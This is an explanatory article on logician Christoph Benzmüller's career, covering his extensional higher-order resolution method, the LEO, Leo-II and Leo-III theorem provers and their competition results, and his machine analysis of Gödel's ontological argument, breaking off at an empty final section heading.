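# Christoph Benzmüller: from higher-order theorem proving to machine ethics

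## Who is Christoph Benzmüller, and what drew him to automated theorem proving?

Christoph Benzmüller (born 1968) is a German computer scientist and logician. Since 2022 he has been Professor of AI Systems Engineering at the University of Bamberg. According to the university's *Prof. Dr. Christoph Benzmüller*, his work includes mechanising ethical and legal reasoning, partly to control autonomous AI systems. He came to that subject from mathematical logic. The two are connected because anyone who wants a machine to obey explicit moral or legal rules has to write them in a language precise enough for a machine to reason in, then find out what follows from them and whether they contradict one another. Benzmüller spent the first part of his career on such languages and on programs that reason in them, mainly for use in mathematics.

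### Provers, higher-order logic and extensionality

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches by itself for a proof of a statement from given assumptions. With a proof assistant, a person writes the proof and the machine checks every step. The two work well together because a proof written for a proof assistant needs many small, tedious steps, and a prover can fill in some of them.

Both kinds of program need a formal language. First-order logic allows general statements about individual things. "Every human is mortal" becomes

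∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x))

which reads: for every x, if x is human, then x is mortal. The variable x ranges over individuals, while Human and Mortal stay fixed. Higher-order logic (HOL) has variables for properties, sets and functions as well. "Things that share all their properties are one and the same thing" becomes

∀x ∀y ((∀P (P(x) → P(y))) → x = y)

where P ranges over properties. This second formula matters for what follows, because many higher-order systems have no separate notion of equality. They define "x equals y" to mean that y has every property x has, a definition logicians call Leibniz equality.

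Benzmüller works in the version of HOL that the American logician Alonzo Church published in 1940. Every expression in it has a type, which determines whether it stands for an individual, a truth value, or a function from one type to another. A set is a function that returns "true" for its members and "false" for everything else.

The extra expressive power saves a lot of writing. Benzmüller and Kohlhase (1998), in *System Description*, give the example of Cantor's theorem, on the size of a set compared with the collection of its subsets, which HOL expresses elegantly and first-order logic only at length. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no system of proof rules can derive every truth of HOL if "all functions" really means all of them. In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin showed that complete systems of rules do exist if the range of functions is allowed to be smaller, as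 long as it contains enough of them to give every formula a value. Designers of higher-order provers have usually aimed for this "Henkin completeness" ever since.

To reach it, a prover has to handle extensionality. The functions x + 1 and 1 + x are different instructions, since one adds 1 to the number and the other adds the number to 1. But they give the same result for every number, so mathematicians treat them as one function. Functional extensionality is the principle that functions which agree on every argument are equal. Boolean extensionality is the counterpart for statements, and says that two statements stand for the same truth value if both are true or both are false. People apply both principles without noticing. But a program that compares expressions symbol by symbol treats x + 1 and 1 + x as different, so someone has to program it to infer that functions with the same results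 are equal.

### From Saarbrücken to Pittsburgh

Benzmüller began studying computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken in 1989. In *Symbolische Kontrolle für subsymbolische Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2025), he writes that he was a largely bored student until he heard Jörg Siekmann lecture in the early 1990s. According to the Saarland Informatics Campus' *Professor Jörg Siekmann turns 85*, Siekmann took up Germany's first professorship in artificial intelligence at Kaiserslautern in 1983 and moved to Saarbrücken in the summer term of 1991, which is consistent with Benzmüller's account.

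Siekmann told the students that their generation would see machines become more intelligent than humans in demanding fields, perhaps in general, and that such machines would come to reproduce without human help, as a new species. Benzmüller writes that this gripped him because it contradicted the worldview of his Christian upbringing, and that it kept him from changing subjects as he had planned. He wanted to know what separates humans from machines, and whether human intelligence has some core feature that no machine can reach. At first he expected to find answers in automated theorem proving. The appeal is understandable, because there is a definite answer to whether a machine has proved something that mathematicians could not.

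Benzmüller was recalling this some thirty years later, when he had views on AI safety to defend, and his account may be tidier than the events were. But his two theses do support it. For his diploma, which he finished in 1995 under Jacques Loeckx, he wrote a formal specification of a medical computer program. A formal specification sets down in mathematical language what a program must do, so that a theorem prover can later help to show that the program does it. Benzmüller's *Curriculum Vitae* of 2017 lists the thesis as a case study in the specification language OBSCURE. His doctorate aimed instead at stronger provers, which might one day outdo mathematicians. He recalls that the two aims, safe systems and powerful ones, did not seem to conflict, and that work on one could even encourage work on the other. That was reasonable to believe about theorem provers, since a stronger prover can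 verify more programs, and a person or another program can check the proofs it finds.

A scholarship from the Studienstiftung, a German foundation for gifted students, supported Benzmüller's doctoral work from 1996 to 1998. He spent eight months of 1996 and 1997 in the mathematics department of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, at the invitation of Peter Andrews. It was the obvious place to go because Andrews had written his doctorate under Church and led the development of TPS, an automated prover for Church's logic (*Peter B. Andrews*, obituary in the Princeton Alumni Weekly). Frank Pfenning, also at Carnegie Mellon, had a part in the thesis too, but the sources disagree about what it was. The 2017 CV lists Siekmann, Pfenning and Michael Kohlhase as advisors. Benzmüller's later *Curriculum Vitae* lists Siekmann and Kohlhase as supervisors, with Andrews and Pfenning as mentors. The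 university's record names only Siekmann.

### The problem of the doctoral thesis

Benzmüller completed his doctorate in 1999 with a thesis that improves on resolution, a method of automated theorem proving. A resolution prover assumes that the statement to be proved is false. It breaks this and its other assumptions into clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold, and combines them. For example, from "A or B" and "not A or C" it derives "B or C". If it derives a clause with no alternatives, the assumptions contradict each other, which proves the original statement.

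Two clauses can cancel like this only if the expressions in them match. Unification is the procedure that makes them match by filling in variables. For example, red(x) matches red(b) once b replaces x. (Siekmann's own 1976 doctorate was on unification theory.) In higher-order logic, a variable may stand for a function or a property, and then no procedure can determine in every case whether a match exists.

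Benzmüller (2002) reviews the earlier attempts in *Comparing Approaches to Resolution Based Higher-Order Theorem Proving*. Andrews published a higher-order resolution method in 1971, when higher-order unification was still an open problem, so his rules let the prover guess which expressions to substitute for variables. Gérard Huet improved on this in 1972 by postponing unification, so that the prover carries unsolved matching problems along as conditions and returns to them later. Huet's method covers simple cases of functional extensionality, but neither method handles the full combination of the functional and Boolean principles. Henkin completeness requires adding the principles as infinitely many extra axioms, because the functional principle needs a separate version for each type of function. Each axiom also introduces variables that stand for arbitrary properties, and the search becomes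 undirected because these variables can combine with almost anything.

A small example from the same paper shows how bad this gets. Collecting everything that is red and a ball gives the same set as collecting everything that is a ball and red. In HOL, this is written as an equation between the functions λx. red(x) ∧ ball(x) and λx. ball(x) ∧ red(x), where λx marks x as the input and ∧ means "and". A resolution prover starts by negating this equation, which under Leibniz equality means that some property p holds for one set but not the other.

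In Andrews's system, no rule applies to these two clauses. The prover must guess which formulas to put into the Boolean axiom and then the functional axiom, and combine the results. Huet's system combines the two clauses but must then match the two set descriptions. The match fails because the descriptions contain no variables to fill in and their symbols are in a different order, so this prover must also guess formulas for the axioms.

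The thesis replaces the axioms with rules that apply when a match fails. In the example, the new rules first strip off p, which leaves the claim that the two functions differ. Functions that differ must differ on some object, so the prover names such an object s and infers that "red(s) and ball(s)" differs from "ball(s) and red(s)". Both sides are truth values, so by Boolean extensionality one must be true and the other false. This is an ordinary logical statement, which the prover can break into three clauses: s is red; s is a ball; s is not red or s is not a ball. These clauses immediately contradict each other. The record of the thesis, Benzmueller (1999), *Equality and extensionality in automated higher-order theorem proving*, describes the key idea as recursive calls from unification to the overall search for a contradiction. Unification, previously a subroutine that reported success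 or failure, can now pass a failed match back to the whole prover as a new problem.

A simpler approach is to build equations such as "A and B" equals "B and A" into the unification procedure. Other researchers had done this, and it works for the red balls, but not for Benzmüller's second example. Suppose that p is a property of truth values, and that p holds of a and of b. Then p also holds of "a and b", because "a and b" always has the truth value of a or the truth value of b. Which one depends on the case, so neither "a equals a-and-b" nor "b equals a-and-b" is provable alone, and no list of equations helps. With the new rules, both failed matches go into the same pool of clauses. The first means that a is true and b is false, and the second means that b is true and a is false. These contradict each other, which completes the proof.

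In *Extensional Higher-Order Resolution*, Benzmüller and Kohlhase (1998) proved that the method is Henkin complete without any extensionality axioms. An early version had appeared in June 1997 as a Carnegie Mellon research report, and Benzmüller later described its rules as the first set sufficient for this kind of completeness. His thesis added two systems that treat equality as a basic notion with its own rules, whereas the 1998 method relies on the Leibniz definition of equality.

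The completeness proof still needed a rule that guesses values when both sides of a match begin with a variable. Benzmüller conjectured, but did not prove, that provers could omit it. Proving a system of rules complete also does not guarantee that a program based on it is complete. Benzmüller, Brown and Kohlhase (2004) count early versions of Benzmüller's own prover, along with TPS, among the systems that were not Henkin complete.

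### LEO, Omega and the return to Saarland

That prover was LEO, short for "Logical Engine for Omega". Omega was the Saarbrücken group's proof assistant, a program that helped users build mathematical proofs. Sultana and Benzmüller explain that the designers meant LEO to solve selected subgoals of such a proof without the user's help.

In each round, LEO took the lightest clause that came from the negated statement and combined it with the clauses it had already processed. An ordinary prover would discard any result whose matching conditions have no solution, but LEO stored the ones where extensionality might still help and came back to them later. This is how it proved the theorem about a, b and "a and b". Benzmüller and Kohlhase reported that no other automated higher-order prover could prove it.

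They also ran LEO on a published collection of theorems about sets. It proved all but two, most of them in under a second on a 1990s desktop processor, and did better than five well-known first-order provers, including Otter and SPASS. All five failed on one problem that LEO solved in ten milliseconds. The comparison somewhat favored LEO because it received the theorems in higher-order form, with sets as functions, and much of its advantage came from that formulation. That arguably supports a thesis about the value of higher-order logic, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how well LEO itself was engineered.

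LEO struggled with some other problems. One was to prove that there are only four functions from truth values to truth values: one leaves its input alone, one reverses it, and two ignore it and return either "true" or "false". A student can check this with a small table, but LEO needed up to 25 seconds, and its clause numbering had passed 1,600 by the time it reached the contradiction. LEO missed two set theorems for a related reason. It managed the hard part, which was turning them into first-order clauses, but then produced more of these clauses than it could handle.

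After his doctorate, Benzmüller spent the year 2000 in Britain, eight months at Birmingham and four at Edinburgh. At Birmingham, a British research grant funded his work with Manfred Kerber on "agent-oriented reasoning", in which several independent programs work on a proof at once. He returned to Saarland University in 2001 as an assistant professor, became an associate professor in 2004, and helped lead two projects there. One extended Omega along the lines of the Birmingham work. The other, DIALOG, was about how a student might discuss a proof with a mathematics program in ordinary language.

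Both belonged to a large research centre for which Siekmann was spokesman. Benzmüller remembers evening discussions at its retreats about how well rule-based AI and AI that learns from data would complement each other, but projects still used one approach or the other. He puts this down to immature technology on both sides and a certain rivalry between them.

First-order provers were fast at handling the kind of clause that overwhelmed LEO, so by 2005 LEO was passing such clauses to one of them, Bliksem. In 2006 Benzmüller went to Cambridge to build a successor, Leo-II, around this division of labour.

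## How do the provers Leo-II and Leo-III work, and how well have they done?

The Cambridge project ran from October 2006 to October 2007. Benzmüller worked there with Lawrence Paulson, the original author of the proof assistant Isabelle, and two Saarland students, Frank Theiss and Arnaud Fietzke, assisted. The British research council EPSRC awarded the project £92,512, according to a University of Cambridge poster. According to *LEO II*, the university's web page for the grant, the project aimed to build a prover that could handle problems from verification and connect easily to proof assistants such as Isabelle. The old LEO could run only inside Omega, but Leo-II became a separate program of about 12,500 lines that anyone could install.

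### How Leo-II finds a proof

Suppose Leo-II has to prove that the union of A and B equals the union of B and A. In HOL, the union of A and B is the property of being in A or in B. With ∨ for "or", the goal is that for all A and B

(λx. A(x) ∨ B(x)) = (λx. B(x) ∨ A(x))

Leo-II begins by negating this. It assumes that there are two particular sets, a and b, whose unions differ:

(λx. a(x) ∨ b(x)) ≠ (λx. b(x) ∨ a(x))

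From here the proof starts out like the one about the red balls, with "or" in place of "and". The extensionality rules from Benzmüller's thesis supply an object s on which the two sides differ:

(a(s) ∨ b(s)) ≠ (b(s) ∨ a(s))

Leo-II breaks this into clauses which, leaving out repetitions, come to three (¬ means "not"):

a(s) ∨ b(s)

¬a(s)

¬b(s)

Leo-II's new step is to copy these clauses into a separate store, translate them and pass them to a first-order prover, usually E. It classes them as first-order because none of them contains a λ or has a formula as an argument. E combines the first clause with the second to get b(s), and b(s) with the third to get the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Leo-II then stops and reports the original statement as proved.

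Leo-II hardly needs E's help with three clauses, but Benzmüller, Paulson and colleagues give an example in *LEO-II* where it does. The theorem concerns modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", which Benzmüller had begun to explore as a side project. Leo-II turned the theorem into 70 clauses, and E generated more than 20,000 more before reaching a contradiction. The whole proof took 2.48 seconds on a notebook computer. Without E, Leo-II generated too many clauses and got stuck.

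If the first batch of clauses contains no contradiction, Leo-II keeps combining clauses itself and calls the outside prover again at intervals, which in the 2008 version means every ten rounds. Some proofs also require a guess. In *Progress Report on Leo-II, an Automatic Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Benzmüller, Paulson and colleagues give the example of proving that some relation is not an equivalence relation. The negation of this theorem implies that every relation is reflexive, meaning that it relates everything to itself. To refute this, the prover must find a relation that is not reflexive. Leo-II tries the empty relation, which relates nothing to anything, and immediately gets a contradiction.

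Leo-II also fixes LEO's trouble with a simple theorem, that there are only four functions from truth values to truth values. When a variable stands for such a function, a special rule replaces it with each of the four in turn.

The thesis had proved its rules Henkin complete, but Leo-II is deliberately incomplete. Higher-order unification can go on forever, so Leo-II stops it at a fixed depth and misses any proof that requires going deeper. According to the progress report, Leo-II will probably always be incomplete, and its developers cared more about making it strong on particular kinds of problem. This is a sensible trade, since a complete prover is useless if it takes too long to find a proof. One consequence was that in 2008 Leo-II still could not prove Cantor's theorem, which Benzmüller and Kohlhase had used ten years earlier to advertise higher-order logic.

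### Leo-II in use

The most informative test of Leo-II used Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, which lets a user hand over an unproved step with one click. Sledgehammer selects a few hundred facts that look relevant, translates them for several outside provers, and runs the provers in parallel. Isabelle then tries to rebuild any proof they find, so the user need not trust the provers. In *LEO-II and Satallax on the Sledgehammer Test Bench*, Sultana, Blanchette and Paulson added Leo-II and a rival higher-order prover, Satallax, to the tool and compared them with the first-order provers already there.

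Both were much weaker than the first-order provers, although they occasionally solved a problem that nothing else could. One likely reason is that many of the formulas in Isabelle are largely first-order, so a higher-order prover's extra abilities seldom matter. Another is that Leo-II coped poorly with extra facts. It did best with only 40 background facts, compared with 60 for Satallax. The result is more believable because Sultana and Paulson also co-authored Benzmüller, Sultana and colleagues (2015), *The Higher-Order Prover Leo-II*, and so had no reason to make Leo-II look bad.

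By the time of these tests, Benzmüller had left Saarland. Sources give dates from 2006 to 2008 for his habilitation there, the German qualification for a professorship. *The EPSRC Project EP/D070511/1*, the report on the Cambridge LEO-II project, gives 2007 as the year he finished it, while his CV gives July 2008. The later date may be that of his formal licence to teach, which the CV lists with the habilitation. He was then a full professor at the International University in Germany, in Bruchsal, for 2008 and 2009, and a senior researcher at the American company Articulate Software from 2008 to 2011.

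Leo-II was also used on a different kind of problem at Articulate Software, a company that works on the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO). SUMO is a large collection of formal statements about general concepts. The developers connected Leo-II to Sigma, the software in which people edit and query SUMO. Pease, Sutcliffe and colleagues explain in *Large Theory Reasoning with SUMO at CASC* that SUMO problems come with large numbers of axioms, and that a proof typically needs only a few of them. Leo-II is not well suited to such problems because it does best with 40 facts.

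Benzmüller entered Leo-II under the company's name in the 2010 CASC, the yearly competition of automated theorem provers. According to the LEO-II home page, Leo-II won the higher-order division. CASC has separate divisions for different types of problem and takes most of its problems from TPTP ("Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers"), the field's standard library.

Leo-II won in 2010 against only three rivals, which Sutcliffe (2010) lists in *Proceedings of the 5th IJCAR ATP System Competition CASC-J5* as Satallax, an automatic version of Isabelle, and Peter Andrews's TPS, the previous year's winner. That year was also the first in which higher-order logic had a full competition division. Benzmüller had helped to create the contest. According to the LEO-II project report, he helped to design the common language for higher-order problems and to organise a first, informal contest planned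 for 2008. This gave Leo-II no obvious advantage in 2010, because the organisers picked the problems at random and disguised them.

### What Leo-III changed

Leo-III is mainly the work of Alexander Steen, who developed it for a doctorate at the Free University of Berlin between 2015 and 2018. Benzmüller, who had held a research fellowship there since 2012, supervised the work. *Extensional Higher-Order Paramodulation in Leo-III* (Steen and Benzmüller, 2019) describes the prover.

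The biggest change in Leo-III is how it handles equations. Resolution cancels whole statements against each other, but Leo-III uses paramodulation, which also replaces equals by equals inside a statement. From "the capital of France = Paris" and "the capital of France is large", it derives "Paris is large" in one step. If the equation is only one alternative in its clause, the other alternatives carry over to the result as conditions. Benzmüller's thesis already contained a system with paramodulation, but as an addition to resolution, and that system still expanded some equations into their Leibniz definition. Leo-III doesn't expand equations this way because doing so makes the search much harder.

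Unrestricted replacement can loop forever. First-order provers prevent this by ranking expressions, roughly by size, and replacing larger ones with smaller ones. This fails in higher-order logic. For example, if f is the function that returns c for every input, the expression f(c) equals c but also contains c. A ranking that puts every expression above its parts, and treats expressions with the same computed value alike, would have to put c above itself. Leo-III therefore uses rules of thumb to limit replacements, but it still produces many superfluous clauses. Steen proved the basic rules Henkin complete, but neither he nor Benzmüller claims this for the whole program, which adds many practical shortcuts.

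One of these shortcuts allowed Leo-III to prove a version of Cantor's theorem that every earlier higher-order prover had failed to prove. The theorem is that no function can label every set of objects with a different object. Leo-III assumes that such a function f exists. Its special rule then introduces a function g that recovers each set from its label, so that g(f(X)) = X for every set X. Now let D be the set of all objects z that are not in g(z). By this definition, f(D) is in D exactly if it is not in g(f(D)). But g(f(D)) = D, so f(D) is in D exactly if it is not in D, which is a contradiction. Leo-III finds the set D by itself, using the same sort of guessing as Leo-II.

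Leo-III also makes more use of outside provers than Leo-II did. It can run several at once and continue its own search while it waits for them. Many first-order provers can now distinguish types of object, so Leo-III doesn't have to add that information to its translations for them, as Leo-II did.

The third change is that users can write problems directly in certain other logics, including modal logics and deontic logics (logics of obligation and permission). Leo-II users had to translate such problems into HOL by hand, which was tedious and easy to get wrong. In Leo-III, the user names the logic at the top of the file, and the program does the translation. It covers more than 120 variants of modal logic. Leo-III also reports when a problem's axioms contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. It found 15 such cases in the TPTP library.

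### How good is Leo-III?

Steen and Benzmüller tested Leo-III on 2,463 higher-order theorems from TPTP, allowing 240 seconds of processor time for each. A problem counted as solved only with a written-out proof.

| Prover | Solved | Share | Average waiting time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satallax 3.2 | 2,140 | 87% | 12.3 s |
| Leo-III 1.2 | 2,053 | 83% | 5.6 s |
| Satallax 3.0 | 1,972 | 80% | 17.9 s |
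| Leo-II 1.7.0 | 1,788 | 73% | 6.0 s |
| Zipperposition 1.1 | 1,318 | 54% | 2.7 s |

Isabelle reported 2,022 theorems but printed no proofs, so it scored zero. Leo-III was a clear advance on Leo-II and came close to the best prover in the test. Its waiting time was short partly because it ran on two or three processor cores at once, while the others in the table used one at most. It also used three outside provers, including E, so the score measures the combined system as much as Leo-III itself. But Leo-III proved twelve theorems that no other system in TPTP's records had solved.

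On 580 modal logic problems, tested under various readings of "necessarily", the specialised prover MleanCoP solved more than Leo-III in most settings, with a lead of up to 20%. Leo-III was slightly ahead on average only in the logic S5. This seems a small drawback for a program that handles so many logics, especially for users who don't yet know which one they want.

Others have also tested Leo-III, which helps because developers' tests of their own programs deserve some suspicion. In *GRUNGE*, Brown, Gauthier and colleagues (2019) translated theorems from the library of the proof assistant HOL4 into several logical languages, so that provers of different kinds could attempt the same material. Chad Brown wrote the prover Satallax, so he was unlikely to be biased in Leo-III's favour. According to Steen and Benzmüller, Leo-III solved the most problems, about 19% more than the runner-up. It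 did so because it could read a version of HOL in which one formula can cover many types at once, which few of its competitors could do.

Benzmüller's CV claims a 2019 world championship in higher-order theorem proving with Leo-III, and his university page in Bamberg also calls the prover world champion of that year. *Leo-III won the LTB division* (livio, 2019), a news item from the University of Luxembourg, where Steen was by then a postdoc, is more exact. LTB stands for "large theory batch". In this division, a prover receives a whole batch of problems together. The problems share a large stock of axioms, of which each proof needs only a few. SUMO was one source of such problems in earlier years. The ordinary higher-order division is a separate contest with different problems.

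Leo-III did win a world title in 2019, since CASC is billed as the world championship of theorem provers. But "world champion in higher-order theorem proving" suggests a win in the higher-order division, and the Luxembourg announcement mentions only LTB. The announcement also credits the prover to Steen, whom the CV's line about the award leaves out. The LTB win is still impressive, because Leo-II could not handle large collections of axioms.

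Since then, other provers have overtaken Leo-III. According to the TPTP results, Vampire won the higher-order division of CASC-29 in 2023, solving 452 of 500 problems. E solved 407, Leo-III 302, Satallax 268 and Leo-II 58. Vampire and E began as first-order provers, and the Leo provers had used both as helpers. Their developers have since extended them to higher-order logic, and E now does better alone than Leo-III does with E's help. The division of labour that Leo-II pioneered made sense when only first-order provers were fast, but some higher-order provers are now fast too.

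Results from 2025 show the same pattern. On the 100 higher-order problems without equality in CASC-30, TPTP lists 87 solutions for the newest Vampire, 68 for E and 52 for Leo-III, though paramodulation is of little use on problems without equations. The most recent competition, CASC-J13 in 2026, had 23 systems, according to Sutcliffe in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*. A new version of Leo-III, 1.8.0, took part. A TPTP log shows that on one problem with 6,880 axioms, it discarded only 88 of them as irrelevant. It used 105 of its 180 seconds before starting to search for a proof, and ran out of time.

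## How did provers built for mathematics come to test Gödel's argument for God?

The Leo provers came to be used outside mathematics through a side project on modal logic that Benzmüller began with Lawrence Paulson around 2007. Kurt Gödel's argument needs both of the operators of modal logic, "necessarily" and "possibly", because it moves from the claim that God possibly exists to the claim that God necessarily exists. Leo-II accepted only higher-order logic (HOL), which has neither operator built in. Benzmüller and Paulson defined the two operators within HOL instead of building a new prover.

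### One prover for many logics

Logicians usually explain necessity in terms of possible worlds. A sentence can be true in some worlds and false in others, and "necessarily p" is true in a world w if p is true in every world that w can reach. The relation R specifies which worlds can reach which, and different conditions on R give different modal logics. The weakest, K, puts no conditions on R. In S5, every world can reach itself, if w can reach v then v can reach w, and if w can reach v and v can reach u then w can reach u.

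Benzmüller and Paulson treat a modal sentence as a property of worlds. "It is raining" becomes a function p that returns "true" for the worlds where it rains, and "necessarily p" becomes

λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)

"Necessarily p" is true in a world w if p holds in every world v that w can reach. "Possibly p" requires p to hold in only one such world. HOL, the host logic, is called the meta-logic, and the modal logic modelled inside it is the object logic. This kind of model is called a "shallow embedding" because each modal sentence is itself an expression of HOL.

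The principle "what is necessary is true" holds exactly when every world can reach itself. If a world w can reach itself, then anything true in all the worlds w can reach is also true in w. Conversely, if the principle holds for every p, it holds when p is the property λv. R w v, "w can reach this world". This p is true in every world w can reach, so it is necessary in w. By the principle, p is then true in w, which means that w can reach itself.

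In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller 2025), Isabelle's provers handle such correspondences automatically. Benzmüller also gave Isabelle's counterexample finder, Nitpick, the false conjecture that if every world can reach itself, then whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. Nitpick refuted this with three worlds. World 3 can reach only itself and world 1, and p is true in both, so p is necessary in world 3. But world 1 can also reach world 2, where p is false. So p is not necessary in world 1, and therefore not necessarily necessary in world 3.

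The main advantage of the embedding is that existing provers and counterexample finders work immediately, even for logics that have no prover of their own. Users can also change the logic by changing the conditions on R. The main drawback is that the object logic's own syntax is lost. The prover receives functions on worlds, so it cannot reason about how someone wrote a modal formula or which modal proof rules would derive it. Another drawback is that the embedding can express properties that ordinary modal logic cannot, such as "w can reach this world", which refers to a particular world.

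A deep embedding keeps the syntax by storing each formula as data, with a separate definition of when it is true. But this makes automatic proof harder. Benzmüller's 2025 paper presents deep and shallow versions together, with a function that translates one into the other. Isabelle proves automatically that the two versions always agree. Users can then study formulas in the deep version and search for proofs in the shallow one.

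The 2025 paper covers only propositional modal logic, which has no variables for individuals. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) adds them. A model may contain uncountably many individuals, but the logic has only countably many variables to name them. Benzmüller and Kirchner solved this problem by proving in Isabelle that every such model has a countable part in which the same formulas are true. Gödel's argument also needs variables for properties, and nobody has yet extended the paired embeddings that far. For that logic, the proofs that the shallow embedding is faithful are still on paper.

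### The Berlin years

Benzmüller applied the method to philosophy at the Free University of Berlin, where he held a German Research Foundation Heisenberg Fellowship from 2012 to 2017. He worked on Gödel's argument with Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, a logician at the Technical University of Vienna. His course "Computational Metaphysics" won the Free University's central teaching award in 2015, according to the University of Bamberg.

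In 2015–16 Benzmüller spent time at Stanford, where the philosopher Edward Zalta has long worked on a formal theory of abstract objects. Zalta had already used first-order provers on metaphysical arguments, and he worked with Benzmüller and Daniel Kirchner to apply higher-order tools to his own theory. Benzmüller has also worked with the logician Dana Scott, a Turing Award winner who played a part in the history of Gödel's argument.

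### Gödel's argument

In spring 1970 Gödel asked Scott to preserve some notes, including a sketch of the argument, and keep them confidential. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount that Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission and is still embarrassed about it.

The argument starts from an undefined notion of a "positive" property. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, every reachable world contains something with that essence. Scott's version has five axioms:

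1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

It follows that every positive property possibly has an instance. If one could not have an instance, it would imply every property, including its own negation. The negation would then be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being possibly exists.

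Being God-like is also an essence of any God-like being. Every property such a being has is positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have that too. By axiom 4, these properties are positive in all reachable worlds, so every God-like being there has them.

Suppose that our world can reach a world v that contains a God-like being. By axiom 5, that being exists necessarily, so every world v can reach contains a God-like being. If v can reach our world, then ours contains one too, and by the same reasoning every world ours can reach contains one. Therefore a God-like being necessarily exists.

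### What the machines found

In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014), Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo confirmed that Scott's version of the argument is valid. Nitpick found a model of the axioms, which shows that they are consistent. Leo-II and Satallax proved the theorems, but neither could derive the final conclusion directly from the axioms. Both needed the intermediate theorems, which came from Gödel and Scott, so the provers were checking and filling in a human argument.

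Philosophers had criticised Gödel for relying on the modal logic S5, but tests with the provers showed that the last step of his argument needs only one of S5's conditions, that if one world can reach another, the second can reach the first. The logic with just this condition is called KB. In K, which lacks the condition, Nitpick found a counterexample to the conclusion. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo concluded that the criticism of S5 is "provably pointless". This goes too far, because someone who rejects S5 may be rejecting the condition that the proof still needs.

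In Gödel's own 1970 manuscript, a thing's essence need not be a property that the thing has. Leo-II found that this version of the argument is inconsistent. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), nobody had noticed the inconsistency before the prover detected it in 2013, and the prover's refutation took a long time to understand. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), which Benzmüller wrote with Kirchner and Zalta, explains that the refutation relies on the empty property, which nothing has.

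Once extracted, the contradiction is short. The empty property implies every property, because nothing can have it. Under Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything. If a thing exists necessarily in some world, then every world reachable from that one must contain something with the empty property. This is impossible, so a thing can exist necessarily only in a world from which no world is reachable. But necessary existence is positive, so it possibly has an instance, and some world v contains a thing that exists necessarily. No world is therefore reachable from v. The axioms also hold in v, however, so necessary existence possibly has an instance there too, and some world must be reachable from v.

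Scott's definition blocks this by requiring that the thing have its essence. Gödel had included the same requirement in an earlier version, which suggests that he left it out by mistake. The discovery still shows the value of automated provers, because philosophers had studied the argument for decades without seeing the problem.

The provers also confirmed the known objection that Scott's axioms lead to "modal collapse", meaning that everything true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining. Then a God-like being has the property of being such that it is raining. Since being God-like is its essence, every God-like being in every reachable world has that property too. Each of these worlds contains a God-like being, so it is raining in all of them. The same reasoning works for any truth, including one about what a person chooses to do, so some philosophers read the result as an argument against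 free will, which would be a serious problem for most believers.

Other versions avoid the collapse. In *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019), Benzmüller and Fuenmayor checked two, by the philosopher C. Anthony Anderson and the logician Melvin Fitting, and found them closely related despite their different appearance. Benzmüller has also used the tools to simplify the argument by changing some premises and dropping others. The resulting variants avoid modal collapse and are valid even in K. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, he leaves further study of these variants to theologians and philosophers.

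### The work with Scott and its sequel

The 2025 paper with Scott stays closer to Gödel's manuscript than earlier studies had. It repairs the contradiction in two ways, one using Scott's definition of essence and the other using a rule that the empty property does not count as necessarily implying anything. It also takes up a footnote in which Gödel says that combining "any number" of positive properties gives a positive property.

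The paper left three questions open, mainly about whether the argument still works in S4, which drops the condition that if one world can reach another, the second can also reach the first. Benzmüller raised them in a talk in Berlin in July 2026 and suggested that current AI systems might help. In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) reports that proofs answering the S4 questions followed within a day. But the proofs seemed to depend on expressions that refer to particular worlds, so it was unclear whether they proved anything in modal logic itself.

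He found proofs without such expressions, but they applied Gödel's footnote to a combination of no properties, which he considered too easy to be convincing. He then required at least two different properties and again answered the questions positively, though one version of the argument needed a further adjustment. To dismiss the argument, someone who rejects the two-way condition must therefore also reject the strong reading of the footnote.

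Benzmüller also checked the 2025 study for the same problem. A program certified the existing proofs of 313 of its 427 facts. The proofs of the other 114 contained terms that a prover had inserted, and he wrote new proofs, which passed. This deals with the embedding's excess expressive power for the results that matter here, without a deep embedding.

The study has also become a test for provers. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, turned it into 294 theorems. Six provers together solved 232 of them within a minute each. E and Leo-II solved the most, ahead of Vampire. Leo-II's result is respectable for a prover whose method had not changed for about a decade, but Benzmüller had repaired it for the test, and settings made a large difference. Zipperposition, for example, solved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with the mix of settings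 its developers recommend.

### What the proof does not show

A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true or that "God-like" means anything religious. For example, if there is only one world, which can reach itself and contains only a pebble, and the positive properties are defined as those the pebble has, then all five of Scott's axioms are true and the pebble is God-like. Gödel meant "positive" in a moral and aesthetic sense, but the axioms don't require this.

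Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo acknowledge that judging the axioms "remains a human responsibility". The press was less careful. Gerard's blog post *On the Computational Proof for God's Existence* links to an ABC News story whose web address reads "computer-scientists-prove-god-exists". When Benzmüller won his teaching award, the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* called him "Der Gottesbeweiser", roughly "the man who proves God". The researchers bear some responsibility, because they announce in their abstract that the computer proved that God necessarily exists. They include the qualifier "from Gödel's premises", but a headline writer could easily drop it.

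### One logic or many?

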